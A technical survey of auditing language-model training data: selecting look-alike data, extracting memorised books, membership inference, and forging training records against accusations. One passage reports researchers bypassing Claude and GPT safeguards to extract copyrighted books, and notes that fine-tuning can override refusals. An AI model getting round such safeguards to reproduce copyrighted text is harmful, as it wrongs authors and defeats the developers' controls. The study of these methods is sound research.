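The selected texts were clearly better than random ones, but much worse than the real data on two of the three tasks. The results also depended on which collection the texts came from. For the encyclopedia task, texts selected from film reviews gave an accuracy of at most 18%.

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models to predict ordinary text. For the 3-billion-weight model, the selected texts gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the real data. For the 1-billion-weight model, the figures were 2.61, 4.15 and 2.15. But choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63 for the smaller model, so comparing updates made almost no difference there.

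These experiments found texts that work like the training data, rather than the training data itself. On the news task, a measure of the distance in meaning between the selected and real texts fell only from 1.11 for random selection to 1.07. In a separate check, replacing the selected texts with real ones lowered this distance to 0.685. In the Llama experiments, the distance hardly changed.

The researchers also mixed the real training data into the public collection. As the real share rose from about 10% to 90%, the selected texts became more similar to the training data and produced better classifiers. The researchers suggest an attacker may be able to locate leaked training data this way. Random selection would also pick more real examples as the share rises, so this trend alone is weak evidence that the method can identify them.

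SELECT is therefore more useful for imitating a fine-tuned model than for proving which documents its developer used. It may also help an examiner judge which kinds of text are plausible training data. But a good match can't prove that any particular text was in the training data, because the method found useful texts even when none of them had been used in training.

### How to measure whether a model has memorised a book

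A language model can also reveal training data by generating it. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so a single attempt can miss a passage that the model would often reproduce.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability of the exact continuation. If t₁ to t₁₀₀ are the tokens, the extraction probability is

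p = Pr(t₅₁ | t₁…t₅₀) × Pr(t₅₂ | t₁…t₅₁) × … × Pr(t₁₀₀ | t₁…t₉₉)

The examiner can calculate this without generating any text, by running the real passage through the model once and reading off the probability the model gives to each correct token. The calculation assumes that the model samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so p is zero if any correct token is not among them.

Even if the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, their product p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, so that the model would reproduce it at least once in 1,000 attempts on average. To reach that level, the correct tokens need an average probability of about 87%.

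This threshold is conservative. The researchers applied the test to books published after the models' training had ended, and only copyright notices and well-known quotations passed. In one of these books, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³ percent, a trillionth of the threshold. This is good evidence that passages meeting the threshold come from training data, though not necessarily from a copy of the book itself.

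Cooper and colleagues map a whole book by moving the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so this gives roughly 27,000 overlapping passages. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

### Most books and a few exceptions

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models are known to have been trained on. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular books and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

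Most models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. For Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, coverage was below 2% for most books, and only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection passed the test. But it had memorised practically all of *1984* and 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors in the lawsuit. It gives coverage at stricter thresholds, and the last column counts only passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time.

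| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

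All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine whether a model memorises it. The almost fully memorised books were often very popular. One likely reason is that copies and quotations of famous books appear in many places online, so the training data probably repeats their text. For instance, models from several companies memorised some passages of *Beloved*, and the researchers confirmed that these passages were widely quoted.

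How much is memorised also depends on the model. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but 4% and 6% for two similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices, which can include how thoroughly the developer removes duplicate texts. They don't claim to know exactly why a model memorises one passage and not another.

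Low coverage can also mean that the prompt was too short, so a failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. For other books, coverage levelled off well below 100% as the prompts got longer, and for the book published after training it stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice.

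Measuring coverage requires real text from throughout the book, both to prompt the model and to check its continuations, so high coverage doesn't show that someone without the book could recover it. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's first six tokens as the initial prompt. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Later prompts contained only text the model had generated, apart from chapter headings that the researchers inserted when generation would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter.

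The model produced almost the whole 304-page book. Its output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. This is an extreme case, and the researchers don't expect most books to be recoverable this way. But it shows that a large language model's weights can hold a complete book that someone can extract by prompting the model with a few words.

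### Deployed models

Companies that offer a model only through an online service usually train it to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, and may also filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025 without access to the weights or token probabilities. They supplied a short opening from each book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. They then measured the share of the book that appeared in near-exact passages of at least 100 words, a minimum meant to exclude chance matches.

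The best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models but not those of the other two. They used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised.

Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text. This probably overstates the typical rate, because Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, reproducing nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright.

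The low figure for GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, which could have happened whether or not the rest of the book was in its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised passages even when they refuse direct requests for long excerpts. An examiner who can only send prompts to a service may therefore be measuring its safeguards as much as its training data.

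## Whether one can tell that a document was used in training

An examiner who can't extract a document from a model may still be able to tell whether the developer trained on it. Membership inference tries to answer this narrower question for a document the examiner already has. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions on its training examples differ from its predictions on new ones. They tested this on classifiers trained by commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of their data sets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

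### From low loss to likelihood ratios

The simplest test relies on the fact that training lowers a model's loss on its training examples. For a document x of T tokens, a language model's loss is

loss(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The examiner picks a threshold and flags every document with a loss below it.

A loss threshold often misclassifies documents because a low loss can mean only that a document is easy to predict. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.2 on a formulaic weather report it never trained on, and 3.1 on an unusual letter it did train on. A threshold of 2 gets both wrong. A reference model that trained on neither might have losses of 1.2 and 3.4. The target model's loss is the same as the reference model's on the weather report but 0.3 lower on the letter, which correctly suggests that the target model trained on the letter.

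Other tests are meant to correct for difficulty without a reference model. One divides the document's total log-probability by the length of the compressed document. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the lowest 20%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's generated text. It prompts the model with the start of a document, samples several continuations, and measures how closely they match the real one.

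The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses many reference models. Some of them train on the document and others don't. The examiner records each model's loss on the document, fits one bell curve to each group, and calculates

Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the target model's loss on x, and p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at that value.

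Suppose the reference models that trained on a document have an average loss of 2.8 on it, the others have an average of 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.8, that loss is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the target trained on the document as if it did not. This raises a 50% prior probability of membership to 88%, and a 1% prior to 7%. Flagging every model with a loss of 2.8 or less would catch half of the models that trained on the document and wrongly flag 2.3% of the others.

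With a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio would be only about 1.6, and the same threshold would wrongly flag 16%. The result therefore depends on both how much training lowers the loss and how much the loss varies for other reasons.

### Why early results on language models misled

Companies rarely disclose which documents they trained on, so many researchers have guessed from the documents' dates. For models released between 2017 and 2023, the WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen. Any test that recognises newer writing will do well on this benchmark, even if it detects nothing about training. For example, an article about a balloon that crossed North America in early 2023 can't be in data collected before then.

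Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found that on several published benchmarks, simple classifiers that did not use the model separated members of the training set from non-members better than the best reported attacks did. They recommend replacing these benchmarks with data that developers split at random into training and test sets.

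Hallinan and colleagues' test reached an AUC of 0.64 on WikiMIA with a version of GPT-3.5. They acknowledge the problem with dates and built a harder benchmark from old and recent versions of the same articles. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports how well a classifier can separate members from non-members by their words alone.

### The strongest test on larger models

Poor results on fair benchmarks could mean that the tests are weak or that the models reveal too little about their training data. One team investigated this by running LiRA on GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, trained on web text. They typically used 128 reference models, far more than anyone could afford to train for a leading company's model.

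Testing whether a text was in the training data gave an AUC of 0.68 for a model with 140 million weights that saw about 7 million texts once each. In realistic settings, the AUC generally stayed below 0.7. In a separate run, training on the data ten times instead of once raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Weak tests therefore only partly explain the weak results on language models.

To test how stable the verdicts on individual texts were, the team also trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million weights on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the batch order. The AUC was about 0.75 every time. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on about 18% of the training texts split so evenly across the copies that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. An examiner sees only one copy, so even a correct verdict may depend on the batch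 order the developer happened to use.

### A training run with a twin

The best evidence on real documents comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model with about a billion weights. The institute had trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a mid-training stage, during which the learning rate fell steadily to zero.

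The institute had published the checkpoint from which mid-training started, the data, the code, and finished runs from different seeds. Banaei and colleagues could use one run's seed to reconstruct exactly what that run had trained on at every step. They then repeated the 50-billion-token stage with the same data in the same order, except for some documents they inserted. The published run served as the twin, a version of the model that had never trained on those documents.

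They chose the documents as follows.

1. Collect candidates, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.
2. For documents meant to be new to the model, search all its earlier training data and replace any candidate that shares a passage of 40 words or more.
3. Pair documents from the same source that have similar lengths and were about equally difficult for the model before mid-training.
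4. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.

This produced 7,814 pairs. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens. Some appeared up to 32 times, but the main results cover 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared once.

If L(d) is the average log-probability per token that a model gives document d, the document's gain is

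gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_twin(d)

Suppose the inserted document's score rises from −2.350 under the twin to −2.300 under the new model, a gain of 0.050, while its partner's score rises from −2.438 to −2.410, a gain of 0.028. The partner's gain can't come from training on the partner, so the researchers subtract it from the inserted document's gain, which leaves 0.022.

The average difference within pairs was 0.0221, meaning that training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. The researchers randomly flipped the signs of these differences 100,000 times and never got an average that large.

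### What one document shows

The trace is too faint to identify most training documents. Ranking documents by gain gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the training documents. At 0.1%, it identified 0.19%, barely better than chance. If one candidate in 500 were a training document, more than 99% of the documents flagged at either rate would be false positives.

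Banaei and colleagues also standardised each document's gain by dividing it by an estimate of its random error, based on how much the gain varies from token to token. This raised the share of training documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate to 8.8%.

The twin is a better reference model than any outsider could expect to have, so the researchers also tested more realistic ones.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Caught with the standardised version |
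|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not applicable |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Published run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% |

A run with another seed works almost as well as the twin as a reference model, but it used exactly the same data mixture, which an outsider would struggle to reproduce for most models. No test without a reference model had an AUC above 0.57. Min-K% scored 0.53, compared with an average of 0.66 on *OLMo-Detect*, whose members and non-members match in quality, date and vocabulary but not in difficulty. This suggests that some of Min-K%'s apparent success on *OLMo-Detect* came from the difference in difficulty, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

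The results also varied greatly between sources. With a separate threshold for each source, the plain test detected 52% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers, although the average effect was similar. The posts are short and often formulaic, and their gains varied much less than the papers' did. An examiner who knows a document's source and has comparable non-members can therefore sometimes tell that a single document was used in training.

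These figures may somewhat understate how detectable a single document is. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents at once, which also changed the model's predictions on held-out documents by varying amounts. Much of the variation that hides a document's trace comes from this, and would be absent from a comparison in which only one document differed. The tests also used only token probabilities, while an examiner with the weights could also use gradients or activations. However, each inserted document started at the beginning of a training window, which may have made it easier to detect.

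### Why a dozen documents succeed

The average difference within a pair was 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For a single pair, the effect is only about 0.7 standard deviations, so it is easily lost in the variation. Averaging over n independent pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309/√n. With 13 pairs it is 0.0086, so the same effect is about 2.6 standard deviations.

A test has 80% power if it detects a real effect 80% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the standard approximation for the number of pairs needed is

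n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

where 1.645 comes from the false-positive rate, 0.842 from the power, and 0.71 is the ratio of the effect to its standard deviation. This rounds up to 13. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 of their real pairs at random, the test detected the training 81% of the time. They needed 14 pairs with the other-seed reference and 87 with the checkpoint from before mid-training.

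A false-positive rate of 5% is high for an accusation. Replacing 1.645 with 2.326, the value for a rate of 1%, gives about 20 pairs, which is still few for a publisher with thousands of articles.

Longer documents only partly make up for having fewer of them. For arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the researchers scored only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored 4,096, but scoring the rest of each paper added almost nothing. More tokens reduce the random variation within a document but not the variation between documents, which accounts for most of the uncertainty about long papers.

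Averaging also can't remove a systematic difference between the groups. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and the new model improved on arXiv papers in general. Papers it had never seen gained 0.0421 on average, more than the 0.0232 that came from training on a particular paper. In a comparison of 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, and adding more papers would have made this wrong answer look more certain.

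### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Repeated exposure makes single documents much easier to detect. For arXiv papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies inserted | Average effect per token | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

There were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, so one or two held-out papers determined those thresholds and the percentages are rough. The trend fits the earlier evidence on famous books.

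Training on other data gradually weakens the trace a document leaves. Banaei and colleagues scored the documents at checkpoints taken every 1,000 updates in a run of 23,852. The effect peaked at 0.084 for documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, and at most 21% of that peak was left at the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had a lower peak of 0.022 but kept 82% of it, so the final effect was about 0.018 for both groups.

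The early documents had a stronger initial effect because the learning rate was still high, but that effect had more time to fade. With this learning-rate schedule, the two differences nearly cancelled out, so someone who examined only the final weights could have concluded that the model forgot nothing, even though the decay was visible in the intermediate checkpoints.

The researchers then post-trained both the new model and the twin using the institute's recipe, which included supervised fine-tuning, training on human-style preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. At the stage corresponding to the released chat model, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697, partly because post-training changed which documents showed the strongest traces. Post-training is thus not a reliable way to remove the evidence, unlike differential privacy, which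 limits it from the start.

### The argument that the false-positive rate is unknown

Copyright holders want to use membership inference tests as evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the tests can't serve as such evidence, because nobody can establish how often they would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the document.

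To define the false-positive rate, they imagine that a developer has collected a document x and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate is then

FPR = Pr[the test flags x], over models trained without x

To estimate it directly, an examiner would have to train many such models, which is far too expensive for a large commercial model.

Most researchers instead estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on other documents that the model can't have seen and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose that models trained without x have a low loss on x half the time, by chance, and always have a high loss on every other unseen document. A test that flags low losses would seem to have a false-positive rate of zero, but it would wrongly flag x for half of the models trained without it. The unstable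 results across the 127 copies of one model suggest that chance also matters in practice, though to a lesser degree.

Comparison documents written after the model's cutoff date differ from earlier documents in topic and style, as the flawed benchmarks showed. An examiner can reduce this difference by comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff, but the result does not apply to older documents. The comparison may also fail to detect a website that the developer did use, if the developer copied it a year before the cutoff.

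Maini and colleagues (2024) propose a test that compares a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also affects what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because so many people have written about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

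### Tests with a known false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues do accept the planted-string test, in which the owner draws one string from a set 𝒳 of equally likely ones and hides it in a web page for crawlers to collect. The examiner later ranks all the strings in 𝒳 by the model's loss and flags the model if the planted string is among the k lowest. Then

FPR ≤ k / |𝒳|

where |𝒳| is the number of strings. With 1,000 strings and k = 10, the limit is 1%. If the developer didn't use the string, the model can't depend on which one the owner drew. At most ten strings can be among the ten lowest, so the chance that the planted one is among them is at most 10 in 1,000. This holds for any model, however oddly it behaves on particular strings.

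The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes or discusses it. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which make a randomly chosen set of words slightly more frequent throughout a text and work for a similar reason. Neither method helps an author whose work is already online without a string or watermark.

For a work that already exists, one test is whether the model can be prompted to reproduce a passage verbatim. If an examiner tries |𝒫| prompts and the model could plausibly have responded with any of |𝒰| equally likely texts, the chance of getting the author's text by luck is at most roughly |𝒫|/|𝒰|. With 1,000 prompts and a trillion plausible texts, that is one in a billion. Nobody can count the plausible texts exactly, and they are never equally likely, but for a long, distinctive passage and a short prompt there are so many that this hardly matters. A predictable continuation,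 such as "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4", is not evidence that the text was in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues' check on books published after the models' training supports this, but extraction works for few documents.

### How the OLMo experiment bears on the argument

Banaei and colleagues carried out the random draw that Zhang and colleagues imagine, with each pair of documents serving as a set of two strings from which the owner draws one. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of the real pairs, or about 11 out of 13. An examiner guessing at random which document in each pair the developer used would have a 92 in 8,192 chance, or about 1.1%, of getting at least 11 of 13 right. A test on a collection can therefore meet Zhang and colleagues' standard if someone chose the documents at random and kept the other half of each pair out of the training data.

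The single-document results don't fully meet this standard of proof. Their 1% false-positive rate is the share of held-out documents that the test flagged in one model. Because coin flips decided which documents were held out, this is a fair estimate of the average rate for similar documents, but the risk for any particular document could be much higher or lower. The rate also applies only to this model, not to a commercial one. Even at this rate, the test missed over 90% of the documents used in training, so the dispute about proof makes little practical difference for most long documents.

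Real claimants are usually in a much worse position, because they published all their work and have no similar texts that were left unpublished at random. They have to find comparison documents afterwards, which can fail badly, as it did when arXiv papers were compared with StackExchange posts. An author could prepare for a future dispute by writing pairs of similar texts and publishing one from each pair at random, provided the published texts don't become well known enough to influence other writing.

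Zhang and colleagues' claim that no one can establish the false-positive rate is strongest for models whose developers keep the data and methods secret. For an open model like OLMo 2, an outsider with enough computing power can estimate the rate by training new versions without a given document. But the outsider can also search the published training data for that document, so membership inference is mainly useful for checking whether the published data is complete.

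A developer accused of training on a document may also try to refute the claim by presenting a different data set that could have produced the same weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies this situation.

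## Whether other data could have produced the same weights

A developer who has saved every checkpoint can answer an accusation about its training data with a forged record that keeps the checkpoints but changes the list of data. In Thudi and colleagues' method, the forger starts from a true record of training on one data set and replaces its batches with batches from another. Each replacement has to produce nearly the same update as the original batch, so that a verifier who replays the step gets weights close to the next checkpoint.

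The two batches in the first section's example matched only when both weights were 1, but some batches have the same average gradient at any weights. Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts w·x, and the loss is again half the squared error. The real batch contains input 1 twice, with targets 4 and 0. The gradients are w − 4 and w, which average w − 2. A batch with the same inputs but targets 3 and 1 has gradients w − 3 and w − 1, which also average w − 2. Training on either batch takes the weight through the same values toward 2. A developer accused of using the example with target 4 could present the other batch, and every training step would pass verification.

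Now suppose the closest substitute has targets 2.9 and 1, so the average gradient is w − 1.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, every replayed step ends 0.005 away from the recorded weight. A verifier would accept the record with a tolerance of 0.01 but reject it with a tolerance of 0.001. The errors don't accumulate, because each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint. Someone who actually trained on the substitute would end at 1.95 instead of 2.

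Thudi and colleagues' definition covers whole records. Write U(θ, batch) for the weights that one update on a batch produces from θ. A data set D′ forges D with error ε if, for every exact record of training on D, there are batches from D′ such that

‖θ(t+1) − U(θ(t), batch′(t))‖ ≤ ε at every step t

The checkpoints θ(t) stay the same, and only the batches change.

If D and D′ forge each other with ε = 0, then any weights a developer can reach by training on one can also be reached by training on the other, given the same starting weights and training rule. This is because every run on D has a matching run on D′ that passes through the same checkpoints, and vice versa. Even a complete set of checkpoints therefore can't show which data set the developer used.

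### Searching for a substitute batch

Thudi and colleagues expect close matches to exist because an update is an average. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over b independent examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a batch's update is at least ε from the average over all possible data is at most

σ² / (b·ε²)

With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 10%. Two independent batches then have at least an 81% chance of both being within 0.1 of that average, and so within 0.2 of each other. For any fixed tolerance, the probability approaches 1 as batches grow. But the required batch size grows in proportion to 1/ε², so the same guarantee at ε = 0.000001 would need batches of ten trillion examples.

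A search can do much better than this guarantee. To remove one disputed image from the record of a small digit classifier, LeNet5, Thudi and colleagues repeated three steps for the batches that contained it:

1. Draw a pool of training images that excludes the disputed one.
2. Draw many candidate batches from the pool and calculate the update each would cause.
3. Keep the batch whose update ends closest to the next checkpoint.

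With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the pool held only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Using larger batches reduced the error far more than using larger pools or swapping individual images afterwards.

### Claims of unlearning

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to erase their data, and a developer may also have to remove the data's influence from a trained model, a process called machine unlearning. Exact unlearning means retraining without the data. Because retraining is expensive, developers may use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to resemble those that retraining would have produced.

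Thudi and colleagues object that a developer could meet the second standard by doing nothing. If the data set without the person's example forges the full one, training without the example could have produced the existing weights, so they already meet the standard. Asking for a record of the retraining doesn't solve the problem, since the developer can take the old record and replace the batches that contain the example.

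Thudi and colleagues conclude that "this model was not trained on x" can't be defined as a property of the weights. It is a claim about how the model was trained, so an outsider has to be able to audit the training. Checking the computation isn't enough, because a developer can compute a genuine update on a forged batch. They therefore think the auditor may also need to restrict where the data come from. A commitment to the batches before training would also help against the search above. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving unlearning without revealing the data, is explicitly designed to resist forging and counts substitute batches of any size as forgeries.

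The final weights hold too few bits to single out one data set, so someone who has only those weights has very strong reason to conclude that other data could have produced them. This limit is much looser for a verifier who has every checkpoint. Each checkpoint of a model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, while specifying a batch of 4 million tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes only about 64 million bits. Two batches could still give the same update, but a checkpoint has more than enough bits for every batch to give a different one.

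### Refuting a membership claim

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* uses forging as a defence against membership inference. An owner accused of training on an example presents a training record without it, which the researchers call a proof of repudiation. To prepare such records for every training example, they split the training set into a few parts. At each step, they found one good substitute batch for each part that contained none of that part's examples, and reused it for all of them. By their formula, covering 5,000 examples can take 1,500 gradient calculations per step instead of a million.

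They tested this with batches of 100 images on LeNet5, which classified images of digits, and on two classifiers of small colour photographs, with 1.5 million and 5.75 million weights. For each substitute record, they calculated the model it would produce and compared it with the original using up to five membership tests. They counted a record as valid if the two models were close and the tests gave the same results on both. At least 98.8% of the digit images and 87.8% of the photographs had valid records. The substitute batches also used the available images about equally often, so counting how often each image appeared wouldn't expose them.

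However, agreement between membership tests is a weak standard for judging a training record. It shows that the two models behave alike, but not that each recorded step replays as accurately as an honest step would. The second model also isn't a fair example of a model trained without the disputed image, because the researchers chose its batches to imitate updates that the image had helped produce. The image could still influence the model through that choice.

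The researchers argue that the record would raise reasonable doubt in court however the owner made it, because it shows that the model could have been trained without the example. But a possible history can still be very improbable. Copyright disputes are also usually civil cases, in which the claimant only has to show that the use was more likely than not.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for examples described by d numbers, the replacements whose gradients lie within ε of the original's fill a volume of at most about ε^((d−r)/2). The number r roughly counts the directions in which an example can change with little effect on its gradient. With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is one in 100 million, up to a constant. A verifier can therefore assume that a close match is either genuine or deliberately forged, not a coincidence.

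Dixit and colleagues also argue that forgers will have to use unusual data, which a statistical test could detect. This is less convincing, because the forgers described above used ordinary training images and found rare combinations of them by searching.

Some examples have no good substitute. Suppose a logistic regression spam filter has one weight per word. Its gradient on an email is the prediction error times the word counts. If only the disputed email contains the word "xylophone", no other email can change that word's weight, so no substitute batch can reproduce the update. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* proves a general version of this for batches of one example and predicts that outliers will cause the same difficulty in other models. Refutation is therefore least likely to work for unusual examples, which often leave the strongest evidence in the weights. The method also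 fails if the accuser knows the exact size of the training set, because the substitute record uses at least one fewer example.

### Whether an exact match exists

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) gives the first proof that some training steps can't be forged. If a checkpoint meets certain conditions, which a verifier can check, no different set of samples can reproduce the training step exactly. Every checkpoint the researchers sampled met these conditions, including ones that earlier methods would have classified as forgeable.

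The check writes each gradient entry as a whole number of the smallest unit and uses its last binary digit, which shows whether the entry is odd or even. Suppose three examples have the gradients (3, 2, 4), (6, 5, 2) and (1, 4, 7). If two different batches had the same total gradient, the examples that appear in only one of them would add up to an even number in every position, because those from each batch would contribute equal amounts. But every selection from these examples has an odd total in at least one position. The first and third, for instance, add up to (4, 6, 11). So no two different batches of these examples can have the same total gradient, provided no batch repeats an example.

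A verifier can test whether other batches could have produced the same weights with one calculation on a table of odd and even entries, instead of trying every batch. The test can rule out other batches only if the model has at least as many weights as there are candidate examples. LeNet5 meets this condition, with 61,706 weights and 60,000 training images. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) reports that all 55 checkpoints tested from three classifiers were unforgeable at a precision of 26 bits. In a talk abstract, Baluta presents the test as a way to settle copyright disputes over training data.

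The proof covers only a fixed collection of candidate examples, so a forger could look for data outside that collection. It also rules out only exact matches, so it protects a training record only if the verifier accepts no error.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) investigate the first gap in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They prove that in a fully connected network, two different examples with ordinary class labels never give the same gradient. Roughly, the gradient for a unit's bias is an error term, and the gradients for its incoming weights are that error times the inputs, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the example.

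Larger batches hide the individual examples in an average. For a batch of b examples with d numbers each, and a first hidden layer of h units, there are infinitely many exact substitutes if

b·d > h·(d + b)

For a batch of 32 digit images with 784 pixels each and a layer of 8 hidden units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. Suliman and colleagues constructed a substitute for this case with an error of about 10⁻⁷. With 100 hidden units, the right side is 81,600, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee requires the layer to have fewer units than the batch has examples.

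Even where substitute data exist, they may contain impossible pixel values, such as negative numbers, which a verifier can reject at once. Nobody has an efficient method for finding valid substitutes. In *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems*, Suliman (2026) searched every batch in some tiny cases with four inputs and three classes and found no exact match. Suliman concludes that undetectable forging is probably computationally infeasible, but this remains a conjecture.

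### How much error to allow

A verifier who accepts only zero error can reject honest developers. Baluta found that differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by adding numbers in a different order, grew into different models within five epochs. Even a single step leaves some error, so Suliman and colleagues measured how far an honest replay of one step can land from the recorded weights. The table gives the largest errors for LeNet5.

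| How the verifier replays the step | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Same type of GPU, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Same type of GPU, ordinary 32-bit training | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different GPU, ordinary 32-bit training | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Different GPU, deterministic settings | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Training partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

They then ran the existing forging methods on the same kinds of models. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit training and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing a single example was easier, because the rest of the batch stayed the same. The error ranged from about ten times the honest level to nearly 100,000 times, but in bfloat16, with one example replaced in a batch of 100, it was sometimes no larger than honest error.

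A single replacement works best when the model already has a low loss on the disputed example, because the example's gradient is then small and many other examples can replace it. Good substitutes are harder to find early in training, when the loss is usually higher. An example normally appears once per epoch, so in a run of 20 epochs the forger needs 20 good substitutes, including some for these early steps. A verifier who replays all 20 steps has a good chance of finding at least one bad match, but one who samples only a few may miss it.

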